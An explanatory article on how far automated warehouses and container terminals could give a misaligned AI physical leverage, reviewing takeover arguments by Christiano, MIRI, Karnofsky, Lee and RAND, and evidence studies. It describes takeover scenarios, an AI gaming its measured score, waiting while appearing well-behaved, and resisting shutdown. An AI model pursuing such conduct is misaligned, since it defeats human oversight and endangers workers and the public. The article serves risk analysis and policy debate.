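# Which automated ports, warehouses and aviation systems a misaligned AI could take over

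## What it means for an AI to control a physical system

Software directs much of the machinery that moves goods and people. In an automated container port, it sends cranes and vehicles to the next container. In a large warehouse, it dispatches robots that carry shelves, and in an airliner, it holds the course the pilots have entered. How much the software controls varies widely between industries, and in all of them people still do some of the loading, repairing, driving, approving or supervising.

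Some researchers warn that an advanced, misaligned AI could take control of such machines, although others doubt that it would need machines at all. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise because developers do not write a modern AI system's goals directly. They train the system to score better on some measure, which only stands in for what they want. Suppose a company trains a program to run a warehouse and scores it on orders completed per hour. The program may learn to serve customers quickly, or it may learn to put off every awkward order, which raises the score just as well. The company might not notice until the awkward orders pile up, though this small fault is easy to correct. The researchers worry that a more capable system could have a broader unintended goal, predict that people would correct it if they found out,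 and act to prevent the correction.

An AI takes over machines when it directs them against the wishes of those entitled to run them. The power this gives it depends on which part of the system it controls.

### From an order to a moving shelf

Several layers lie between a decision and a moving machine, and a warehouse where robots bring shelves to workers is a clear example. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) described an early system of this kind from Kiva Systems, where all three worked. Low robots drive under shelving units about three feet square, lift them and carry them to a station at the edge of the floor, where a worker takes out the goods.

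The top layer is planning software, which holds the customers' orders and the record of stock. In the Kiva design, this was the warehouse operator's existing management program, and it passed orders down to the control software, the layer that assigns tasks to machines. A central program called the Job Manager chose the shelf, robot and station for each order. The robot's own software then planned a route across the floor and moved the robot along it, and a person carried out the last step.

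*From Simulation to Real-World Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Xie, Li and Thieme, 2018) follows an order for five apples through the same layers. The business software records the sale. The control software finds a shelf with at least five apples on it and sends a robot to fetch the shelf. The software reduces the stock only after a picker takes the apples and confirms. If the picker reports an error instead, the request goes to the back of the queue. Other workers restock the shelves in much the same way.

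Each layer works with partial information. In the Kiva system, a station requests a shelf but has no record of where it is, and a robot receives a request to present one face of the shelf but no reason for the request. This keeps the software simple, but it also means the robot can't judge whether a job makes sense or serves a bad purpose. Only a higher layer or a person can check that.

A machine's built-in controller can check whether a movement is safe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a machine safety law that applies from 20 January 2027, requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to a hazardous situation. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. A mobile machine that runs without a constant operator must perform its safety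 functions by itself, even while carrying out a remote order. It must also work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both.

Manufacturers must meet these requirements, but not every machine in service necessarily behaves this way. Equipment already on the market under the older rules can stay there, and the regulation doesn't cover aircraft, seagoing ships or road vehicles. The rules are also designed to protect people rather than to keep operations running. Many of them work by stopping the machine, so well-designed warehouse robots may be hard to use to harm workers but still quite easy to shut down.

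Industrial engineers often use a more general framework called the Purdue model. Its layers run from sensors and motors at the bottom, through local controllers and the systems that supervise a line or a whole site, up to a company's business network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes where AI fits in the model. Predictive models, which learn from data to forecast events such as equipment faults, typically work in the operational layers, while large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically work in the business layers. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

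People are involved at every level, and much of their work was not intended as a safeguard. For example, someone has to free a jammed robot or replace a worn part. Friction is anything that slows or limits machine action without being meant to, including manual repairs, labour contracts and incompatible equipment.

### Automated, autonomous, or driven from another room

A machine is automated if it carries out a task without a person moving it, and autonomous to the extent that it makes its own decisions during the task. A conveyor belt is automated but makes no decisions. A Kiva robot has some autonomy because it plans its own route and, when two stations need the same shelf, decides which to visit first. But it can't swap its assigned shelf for another.

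People often use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably, but the legal definition is narrower than the everyday sense of either word. The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". The definition does not address whether a machine chooses its own goals.

A crane with an empty cab may still have a driver, who works from camera images in a control room. The EU regulation treats that person as a driver, just like one who rides on the machine. A site that looks deserted can therefore still depend on a full shift of drivers. Remote operation turns the driver's movements into digital commands, which software could in principle issue instead, but until it does, the crane still needs a person to drive it.

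When a human is in the loop, an action does not happen until a person performs or approves it, as when a warehouse picker takes items off a shelf or an operator confirms a change proposed by software. A human on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself, and can intervene. The difference shows when the person walks away. Items stay on the shelf if the picker leaves, but warehouse robots keep moving shelves when nobody is watching them.

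The nearest legal match to a human on the loop is the EU regulation's "supervisor". The supervisor can only receive information and alerts from the machine and remotely start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. These controls may work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to run. But the regulation describes the surveillance itself as "non permanent", so it guarantees a working connection to a supervisor without guaranteeing that the supervisor is paying attention.

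A human in the loop who approves actions is easier to remove than one who handles goods. Approval is a step in software, which a company can change, but replacing a worker who takes apples off a shelf requires a machine that can grasp them. Engineers call this manipulation, which means handling separate objects as opposed to carrying loads from place to place.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment where no human is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The recommendation has no legal force of its own, and how well human oversight works in practice is an empirical question.

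### Control given and control taken

An AI could control machines because people gave it that job or because it took control without permission. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers and regulators describe loss of control. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The literature also distinguishes active loss of control, in which the AI works to undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Loss of control can happen suddenly or over years.

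Companies and researchers have already begun, in a modest way, to hand control of warehouse robots to AI. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes AI models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. The models predict how a fleet will move, and the company hopes to use them to forecast congestion and reroute robots. A separate "centralized coordinator" issues the tasks. Researchers from MIT and the technology firm Symbotic went further, with a learned system that determines which robots go first at each moment, according to Engineers Ireland's *AI system focuses on ensuring warehouse robot traffic runs smoothly*.

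These two systems matter because they show companies putting learned software in or near the control layer for ordinary commercial reasons, and a more general AI could later fill the same place. Neither is the sort of AI that the warnings are about, and a program that has learned right of way on a warehouse floor gives no reason to suspect a wider plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* forecasts that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than suddenly, though this is hard to test.

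To take control of a physical system, an AI would have to deceive the people in charge or get past the protections on their computers. If it has already been given control, it needs to do neither, and the open question is whether people would notice a change in its behaviour and could still withdraw its authority. The machines have the same limits in both cases, so an AI could not make a robot that can only carry shelves do anything else.

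### Three kinds of physical leverage

Physical leverage is what an AI can do in the physical world by controlling a system. It could stop a service, cause harm, or get useful work done without people. A single "danger" score would hide the differences between these three kinds of leverage.

The shelf-carrying warehouse ranks high on the first kind of control because the Job Manager assigned all the work centrally, and robots without assignments leave every picker idle. Wurman and colleagues wrote that their system had no single point of failure, since one broken robot does not stop the floor as a broken conveyor would, but this applies to the robots and not to the Job Manager. The warehouse ranks much lower on harm, because its machines are specialised and stay on a known, controlled floor. It also ranks low on useful work, because the robots can bring shelves to a station but a person has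 to take the items off them.

Few people would notice if a large self-driving truck stopped operating, but on a public road it can be heavy and fast enough to kill someone.

What an AI could do with a machine it controls depends largely on the machine's physical abilities. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argued that general-purpose robots carry more risk than specialised ones because whoever controls them can do more kinds of things. They compared a hacked robot vacuum cleaner with a hacked humanoid robot. They were most concerned about machines that combine mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run an advanced AI. These features also make robots commercially valuable, so they saw few ways to restrict them without an economic cost.

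Useful work is the most demanding of the three. A stoppage or an accident can happen in minutes. To run a warehouse or a port without people, an AI would have to keep it working for months, which includes handling breakdowns, getting spare parts and doing the odd jobs that nobody has automated.

### Five questions for comparing systems

The answers to five questions show how much leverage a system offers and what kind. Each question can be answered for the Kiva warehouse, though many of the figures are the developers' own estimates.

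1. **How much of the work do machines do?** Wurman and colleagues considered a bookseller shipping 100,000 boxes a day with about 75 workers and conventional automation. They calculated that 200 robots would let it manage with 50 fewer. The robots take over the walking and sorting, and a third of the workforce stays.

2. **How many machines does one control point direct?** This is the question of centralised control, where one organisation or piece of software can direct many machines or sites at once. An early Kiva customer, the office-supply company Staples, ran more than 150 robots in one warehouse, and the developers simulated sites with 1,500. A control point that covers one building offers far less than one that covers a company's whole network.

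3. **What can those machines physically do?** Weight, speed, reach and the ability to grasp all count, and so does the space in which a machine can move. Kiva's robots lift, carry, turn and set down. A thousand of them have more carrying capacity than one, but no new abilities.

4. **Which steps need a person?** In the example, people pick and restock. A step that takes one worker a few seconds can hold up everything behind it, so the share of work that machines do is a poor guide to whether they could finish the job alone.

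5. **How fast can people stop the system, or carry on by hand?** Stopping can be quick. The control software that Xie and colleagues described can order a robot to halt at once, and the EU regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop by themselves if the driver loses control. Carrying on is often much harder. Manual fallback, the ability of people to keep a service going or restart it without the automated system, depends on equipment and on practice. At the Staples warehouse the robots handled about half the daily output, which left the older conveyor side for the rest. A site that has removed its older equipment has no such reserve, and CISA warns that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. A stop button can end harm or unwanted work. Against a stoppage it is no help at all, and there the fallback is what counts.

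## Would a misaligned AI need machines, and what is the evidence?

People who warn of an AI takeover disagree about when an AI would gain access to machines. Some expect companies to put AI in charge of warehouses and factories long before anything goes wrong. Others think an AI could start with only computers and an internet connection, and gain access to machines later. Sceptics reply that in both cases the AI would depend on people to keep the power on and repair the equipment.

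### Companies may hand over control themselves

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a 2023 talk at a workshop on AI alignment, Paul Christiano described the route to catastrophe he thought most likely. In his scenario, before anything bad happens, AI systems are already designing and running warehouses, factories and data centres, operating robots, writing most of the world's code and running most investment firms. He thought a lone AI might scheme against an otherwise human world, but he expected trouble to arise more naturally in an economy where few people still understood the most important industries.

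One of his examples was an Amazon warehouse. He said he had little idea how it worked and trusted that someone had organised it sensibly, as most people already do with most technology. In his scenario, an AI usually does the organising.

People who don't understand an industry can't easily judge an AI's decisions in advance, so they have to train it by scoring the results. The AI can then raise its score by corrupting the measurement instead of doing the job well. If a person notices this and lowers its score, the AI may learn to stop cheating or to cheat only where nobody will notice, and Christiano thought it was unclear which would happen.

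In February 2023, Christiano said it was fairly obvious that AI systems running most of the economy could disempower people if they all wanted to, and he expected this to be true even in futures that go well. The controversial claim is that many of them would want to at the same time. When an audience member suggested that people already depended this heavily on technology, Christiano replied that a simultaneous revolt by all existing deep-learning systems would probably be survivable. That answer becomes less reassuring as companies give AI more to run.

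*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in March 2025, argues that AI won't need to seize important systems because people will hand them over "willingly and enthusiastically". MIRI is a nonprofit that wants AI developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control. The essay has a single author, who does not claim to speak for the whole institute.

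The essay's argument starts with an ordinary saving at Google, which in 2016 used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to manage server cooling and cut the energy needed for cooling by 40%. A saving like that soon becomes standard, and going back starts to look wasteful. The essay then compares two investment firms with equally good trading software. One employs a team to study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows the software. If the software reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

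This example works well for decisions that are complete once the software has made them, such as the Kiva Job Manager's choice of shelf and robot. It works less well for picking, because trusting the software more doesn't make a worker pick faster. Competition is therefore likely to remove the people who approve decisions well before the people who handle goods.

The MIRI essay also argues that taking control back would be difficult. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for a minute. Shutting down an AI that much of the economy relied on would cost far more, and governments would have to agree that the threat was real while experts were still arguing about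 it.

The comparison fits an AI spread across many countries much better than one running a single site. A port operator that distrusts its software can turn it off without an international agreement, but it then needs another way to keep working or enough money to stand idle. The essay concedes that today's systems aren't powerful enough to threaten humanity. The worry is that each stronger system will directly replace the last, and will be harder to remove each time.

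Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks companies can delegate a great deal to AI without giving up control. In his 2024 article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones, using the self-driving taxi company Waymo as an example. The car's software steers without human approval, and will sometimes cross a double yellow line to get around a parked vehicle. But the passenger chooses the destination, and Waymo's staff or simpler software decide whom to pick up and what to charge.

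A reader objected that a company run entirely by AI would beat one that waited for human decisions, and that people would end up approving advice they could no longer judge. The MIRI author uses chess to make much the same point, since a novice can't tell why a grandmaster moved a particular piece. Lee answers that a really intelligent system should be able to explain its recommendations to less intelligent people, and that people will want to make trade-offs between cost and safety themselves.

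Lee's distinction seems fairly strong for warehouses. A manager can decide what a site should ship without following every robot's route, and can then check whether the orders went out. Christiano's worry about corrupted measurements applies here too, but deliveries are harder to fake than computer records, because customers whose parcels never arrive will complain whatever the records show. These checks would not catch an AI that did its job properly for years while waiting for a better opportunity.

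Another part of Lee's case is weaker now than when he made it. He pointed out that Waymo's software retained nothing after a ride and that ChatGPT started afresh with each conversation, so neither could pursue a long-term plan. Developers have since put a lot of effort into agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Starting with computers alone

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI wouldn't need machines at the outset. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems are working together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed.

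Karnofsky imagined an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computation than running it. The number of copies the developer could run for a year on the same resources is the computation used in training divided by the amount one copy uses in a year. Using a published set of cost estimates, he put this at several hundred million. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers.

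To make the AIs' lack of bodies seem less important, he compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thought anyone would find that alarming, even though those people couldn't touch anything on Earth. They could still earn money, persuade people to act for them and operate equipment remotely.

Karnofsky agreed that people's ability to unplug the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expected a large population of them to find some way of protecting itself. He also expected companies to have spread AI throughout the economy by then, possibly including control of many robots. His more detailed scenarios, which he described as speculative, include machines because AIs that meant to overpower human societies would eventually need factories and equipment. His argument is therefore that an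 AI could start without physical automation, which would still become important later.

The calculation shows only that there could be many copies. They would also need to share a goal and act on it together, which Karnofsky assumed. Lee doubts that a single AI would face a defenceless public, because developers sell access to the same models to millions of customers, who could ask their own AI for help. Karnofsky replied to this sort of objection that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs prefer to cooperate with one another. Copies of one model might well share a flaw because they share the same training, but it is less clear why models from rival companies would all go wrong in compatible ways.

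Some recent warnings from the industry are about computers too. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. An AI that controlled the internet could disrupt a lot of physical work, since ports and warehouses depend on computers, but this wouldn't give it robots that can do the work instead.

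### Millions of robots and one software update

Vermeer and colleagues compared specialised robots with general-purpose ones in a RAND paper concerned with what happens as capable AI and capable robots spread at the same time. They raised the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or its human users.

Their reasoning is mostly about scale. A robot does what its software directs, and many robots can run the same software. The authors expected the robots in use to far outnumber the officials who oversee them. If developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, it could direct large numbers of robots at once and adapt their behaviour to circumstances. The authors noted that experts don't agree on when AGI will arrive. They were thinking largely of hostile states, criminals and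 other people who might use AI, and treated a misaligned AI as one further possibility.

The number of robots is a poor measure of this danger because the RAND count combines warehouse robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, which have very different abilities. New software can't add an arm to a robot that only carries shelves, so the warning applies best to the robots that most worried Vermeer and colleagues, which are mobile and dexterous and have powerful onboard computers.

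The onboard computer may matter less than the other two abilities. Central software already assigns the work in many warehouses, so an AI could direct simple robots from elsewhere. However, people could stop these robots by disconnecting them from the central system, while a robot with its own AI might keep working.

Despite its alarming phrase about software updates, the RAND paper concludes that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly. Because a general ban would lose much of the benefit, the paper favours safeguards such as remote shutdown, along with restrictions that depend on the robot and the setting. A cleaning robot might be fine in a home but unacceptable in a military command centre. The paper recommends that governments start early, while manufacturers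 can still change their designs cheaply.

### Who would do the repairs?

Lee's main argument against a sudden takeover is that AI depends on people to maintain the physical world. In an earlier article, quoted by a reader at Understanding AI, he wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI runs on servers that need electricity, so if it got rid of the people who do this work, it would soon stop running.

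Replying to Karnofsky in the comments, Lee considered an AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wanted to build enough military equipment to overpower everyone else. He argued that it would need large factories, which in most developed countries require permits from officials who would ask what the factories were for. It would also need skilled workers, some of whom would become suspicious and report it. Obtaining raw materials and completing construction would take years. He thought any private group attempting this would attract attention long before it became a global threat, however intelligent it was.

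This is a good objection to an AI that starts with only money and computers. It's much weaker against the hand-over that Christiano and the MIRI author expect, in which the factories already exist, have their permits and run on AI. Lee accepted this, writing that it was "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed keeping weapons and key infrastructure out of AI's control, though he admitted that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do so. Another reader pointed out that keeping AI and robots out of physical work would mean giving up large economic gains.

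Lee and the MIRI author largely agree that a complete hand-over would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether people can stop before reaching one. That depends as much on what companies and regulators do as on AI.

Lee also expects the physical world to slow an AI down. Replying to readers of another article at Understanding AI, he gave the example of a million fast AIs designing a rocket. They could design it far faster than human engineers, but someone would still have to build and test it. A reader answered that with enough computing power, simulations could in principle replace the tests. Lee replied that only a physical test shows whether a simulation has left out something important, and that a supplier's part may not match its specification. A reader then objected that past data can fill such gaps, since engineers build new skyscrapers without first watching prototypes collapse.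 Repairs seem to support Lee, because a mechanic often has to find out what is wrong with one particular worn or badly fitted machine, and a simulation of a perfect one may not help.

The usual reply is that robots will soon be able to do this work. The reader who quoted Lee's list thought it was "all due to change soon". Driving already looks like the weakest item on the list, since Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, although delivering a parcel also means getting it from the vehicle to the door. Sarah Constantin wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she had seriously underrated the AI industry. She had expected that AI-trained industrial robots would not happen, because training in simulation had a poor record, real-world training was expensive and conventional robots were cheaper.

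Other forecasts point to years rather than months. Vermeer and colleagues cited the Special Competitive Studies Program, a US policy organisation, which judged that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade looked increasingly feasible. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, imagined general-purpose robots making beds and carrying coffee in care homes in 2036, and said that this would remain fiction unless robots became safe enough. These opinions about the direction of robotics don't show that a robot can restore a damaged power line, but they make it unwise to treat Lee's list as permanent.

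Better repair robots would reduce an AI's dependence on people, and would also make people more dependent on the AI. Vermeer and colleagues warned that if robots take over much of the repair work, too few trained workers may be left to restore services after a serious failure.

Dependence on human repairs mainly limits an AI that needs machines to keep doing useful work. It gives little protection against a stoppage or an accident, which can happen before anything needs a spare part. It might still discourage an AI that cared about its own future, because causing a disaster would cut off its supplies. But such an AI would have a reason to wait until robots could replace the repair workers, and its waiting would look like good behaviour.

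### How bad goals would become physical damage

Dubber and Lazar (2025) warn about autonomous cyber weapons in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, but they also complain that AI safety researchers give vague accounts of loss of control. They argue that researchers tend to show that a catastrophe is conceivable without giving much guidance on how to prevent it. In one 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, they write, the mechanism that would turn misalignment into large-scale damage "remains unspecified".

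Much of the argument about machines is vague about how a misaligned AI would use them. Christiano explained why AI systems might want to disempower people and why they might be in a position to do it, but he said much less about what the warehouses and factories would contribute. Some vagueness is reasonable, because people can't expect to predict the plans of something more capable than they are. But without a mechanism, it is hard to say whether automating another crane adds to the danger at all.

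Dubber and Lazar argued that an autonomous weapon can do only so much damage before it runs out of fuel or ammunition or needs maintenance. They therefore compared a single weapon that escaped human control to an industrial accident. Civilian robots also need charging and repairs.

This limit is weaker for a large fleet, which could do more damage before its batteries ran down. It is also weaker before anyone realises something is wrong. An army would stop supplying a weapon that had turned on its own side, but warehouse workers would keep charging and repairing robots that seemed to be working normally. If a company had handed control of its machines to a misaligned AI, people could maintain them for years without knowing the AI was misaligned.

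### What researchers have found in tests

In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined how good the evidence was. It sorted the findings of 19 selected studies of AI behaviour under eight properties that earlier writers had linked to loss of control.

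Three authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the property in question, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the results would hold outside the experiment. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided each one. A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautious ratings made it "weakly plausible" if it supported the concern, or "weakly implausible" if it went against it.

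| Property | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way people score it | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere | Weakly plausible |
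| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing about its own circumstances and using that knowledge | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself and keeping the copies running | Speculative |

Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted. Situational awareness was "highly implausible" under stricter scoring, but more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible".

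The review rated the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The main weakness was that the experiments were often artificial, so none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Some of this may be unavoidable, since nobody can responsibly release a dangerous AI to see what it does. The review also said that it had probably included too many striking positive results, because those attract more attention, and this bias makes the weak overall verdict more notable.

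The review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, so it can't show what the much more capable systems of late 2026 would do. It also doesn't test the MIRI author's argument. Uuk and colleagues looked at active loss of control and left out the passive kind, in which people gradually stop supervising. The ability to operate machinery is not one of the eight properties.

An AI that deceives people or resists shutdown in an experiment might do the same in charge of a warehouse's control software, which is a reason to test it before giving it that job. The experiments can't show whether the built-in controllers would block an unsafe movement, whether workers would notice a change, or how long the machines would run without repairs, because the answers depend on the particular equipment and the people around it. The best available evidence on the hand-over argument is how many decisions port operators,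 warehouse companies and airlines already leave to software, and what happened when that software failed.

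## Automated container terminals

A container terminal is the part of a port where cranes move containers, steel boxes of standard sizes, between ships, trucks and trains. A big port may have several, and different companies often run them. Ports began leaving decisions to software when terminals were first automated, which *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023) dates to 1993, in Rotterdam.

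Most container ports are far from running without people, and even the most automated ones need workers at several points between the ship and the road. This is despite ports avoiding the handling problem that keeps so many people in warehouses. A warehouse picker has to grasp items as varied as apples, books and toasters, while a crane grips every container by the same four corners.

### From ship to truck

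Work starts in the terminal's main building, where planners decide the order for unloading a ship and assign each container a place in the yard, according to a textbook chapter on terminal design by Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis. The terminal operating system, the software that plans where each container goes and which machine moves it, handles much of this.

People with ropes need about half an hour to tie up an arriving ship, while machines that hold the hull by suction can secure it in less than five minutes, according to Notteboom, Pallis and Rodrigue's chapter on automation in the same textbook.

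Even where the cranes are advanced, the first job on board is done by hand. Workers free the containers from the metal rods and locks that hold the stacks in place at sea. Fastening and undoing these rods and locks is called lashing. Knatz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that lashing still required people, although it is one of the main sources of accidents at terminals.

A quay crane lifts containers off a ship and sets them down on the quay below, at a rate of roughly one every two minutes. The driver sits in a cab on the crane at most terminals, but works from a control room at some. *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026), a press release from HHLA, describes the switch to remote control at Altenwerder, one of the company's three container terminals in Hamburg. HHLA planned to bring the first three remote-controlled quay cranes into service there in February 2026. It had six by April,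 according to its *Three additional remote-controlled container gantry cranes for CTA* (2026), and intends to replace all 14 by 2030. About 70 crane drivers had trained for remote operation on a simulator by January.

Cranes at automated container terminals do parts of the loading and unloading by themselves, so the driver has less to do than before. Notteboom and colleagues point out that one remote operator can look after several cranes. This shifts the operator's role from direct control towards supervision. Remote operation has not always made the work faster. An anonymous terminal manager told Knatz and colleagues that remotely operated quay cranes took 20–30% longer per container than cranes with a driver on board.

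The container next goes from the quay to the storage yard. At a conventional terminal, someone drives it there on a truck or in a straddle carrier, a tall vehicle that holds the container between its legs. At a more automated terminal, a driverless vehicle takes it. HHLA expected such vehicles to take over this work at a second Hamburg terminal, Burchardkai, by mid-2026.

In the yard, a stacking crane on rails puts the container in a pile, where it typically stays for three to five days. Terminals automate this step most often. The crane works in a fixed area, the software records every container's position, and nobody needs to be on the ground. Stacks can be five containers high, so reaching the bottom one means moving the others first. An automated crane can do some of this reshuffling when no ship is in port.

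Finally, at the gate, cameras and radio tags identify the truck and its container, and a clerk may check the result on a screen. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the most detailed account of this work. One terminal operator told GAO that its clerks used to deal in person with nearly 5,000 trucks a day and now work from an office. Some terminals have cut many of these jobs, while others have kept a clerk to verify what the cameras read. Since the clerk only approves information, software could replace a clerk far more easily than it could replace a lasher.

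A truck with a human driver then goes to the landward end of the stack. The stacking crane brings the container over, and at some terminals a remote operator takes control to lower it the last few inches onto the truck.

Trains, which carry around half of the containers travelling between Hamburg and inland destinations, need similar work. In August 2026, Railvolution's *Remote-controlled rail handling at Container Terminal Altenwerder* (2026) reported that HHLA's first two remote-controlled rail cranes were in operation. One is new, and the other is an older crane that HHLA converted and that people can still drive from the cab. Workers still reposition by hand the pins that hold containers on railway wagons. Fraunhofer CML's *Successful project* (2025) describes a trial at a working terminal in which HHLA and a German research centre tested a mobile robot for this job. The trial suggests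 that the remaining manual tasks can be small but still take a lot of engineering to automate.

Automated terminals also need people to deal with problems. Open-topped containers and containers of unusual weight don't fit the automated routine, and Knatz and colleagues note that handling them usually interrupts normal operations. Fog or heavy rain can obscure the view from a remote crane's cameras when a driver in the cab might still be able to see. Officials at one highly automated US terminal told GAO that its equipment broke down more often than conventional equipment, but also that the terminal was the most productive in the country and had doubled its capacity. The breakdowns were evidently tolerable, but only because mechanics were on hand.

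### How many terminals are automated

The most useful recent count is Jean-Paul Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, published on the website of the textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*. Rodrigue, a co-author of the textbook who studies maritime business at Texas A&M University, found 76 terminals with some automated container handling, out of about 850 main terminals worldwide. They make up 9.0% of main terminals and, because automated terminals tend to be large, 14.7% of the land occupied by main terminals.

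The count sorts them into three classes, according to how far automation reaches from the yard towards the ship:

| Class | What is automated | Terminals | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated | Usually just the stacking cranes in the yard | 50 | 61.1 hectares |
| Fully automated | Stacking cranes, and transport between quay and yard | 16 | 99.7 hectares |
| Completely automated | All of the above, with quay cranes that are automated or remote-controlled | 10 | 92.0 hectares |

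Rodrigue's map in *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* shows 26 terminals in the two higher classes, or about 3% of the world's main terminals. Completely automated terminals alone make up little more than 1%.

The class names overstate how much automation the definitions require. A terminal can be "completely automated" even if a person steers each quay crane from an office, a gang of lashers works on the ship and mechanics repair the vehicles. GAO uses different definitions. It calls a piece of equipment semi-automated if a person guides the container for the final inches, and fully automated only if nobody has to intervene.

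The total is slightly uncertain too. Rodrigue's map has 49 semi-automated terminals instead of 50, for a total of 75, and Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* gives 77, based on data from the consultancy Drewry and an association of equipment makers. A difference of one terminal changes the share by about a tenth of a percentage point. The share depends more on what counts as a terminal. Notteboom and colleagues put the same 76 terminals at 8.3% of all terminals, which implies a longer list, and Knatz and colleagues cite an older Drewry figure of 1,300 terminals worldwide, which would bring the share below 6%.

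The land figure is the least certain. Rodrigue gives an average of 74.7 hectares for automated terminals and 51.7 for all terminals. These averages imply a share closer to 13% than 14.7%, so the share is best stated as "about a seventh".

Every count shows steady, fairly slow growth in the number of automated terminals. Only eight were operating when the financial crisis reached the ports in 2008–09. *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2022) listed 63, with 62 operating and one still in development. The series based on Drewry's data rose from 68 in mid-2022 (Port Economics, Management and Policy, *Fully and Semi Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2022*) to 77 in 2025, or about three more a year. Notteboom and colleagues expect automation to spread rapidly once about a quarter of terminals have it, but reaching that share at three a year would take more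 than forty years.

That sum may understate the risk, because fully automated terminals have been the fastest-growing class since 2021, while the spread of semi-automated ones has slowed. Operators can install everything at once in a new terminal, but they have to keep serving ships while they convert an old one.

### Why ports have been slow to hand over

In ports, machines have often been slower than the people they replaced. This weakens the argument that competition will force companies to give control to AI, because that argument depends on the software doing the job better.

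Knatz and colleagues collected the evidence, which is patchy because terminals rarely publish productivity figures. The consultancy McKinsey found that a sample of automated ports was 7–15% less productive than conventional ones. According to early figures from an automated terminal in Los Angeles, quay cranes made 20 moves an hour instead of the planned 27. Two operators, one in the US and one abroad, told GAO that their automated equipment was unexpectedly still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another operator went back to its old yard cranes after finding that remote ones were slower and that their drivers disliked them.

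Operators have other reasons to automate. Managers who had already done so ranked safety first, followed by lower costs and steadier performance. Dock labour can make up half the operating costs of a conventional terminal, and machines can run without breaks. But the equipment is expensive, and a few US ports and operators thought it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, by which time the equipment would be wearing out. One person GAO interviewed put the minimum volume for a return at 2.5 to 3 million TEU (one TEU is the capacity of a twenty-foot container) a year, which is more than most US ports handle.

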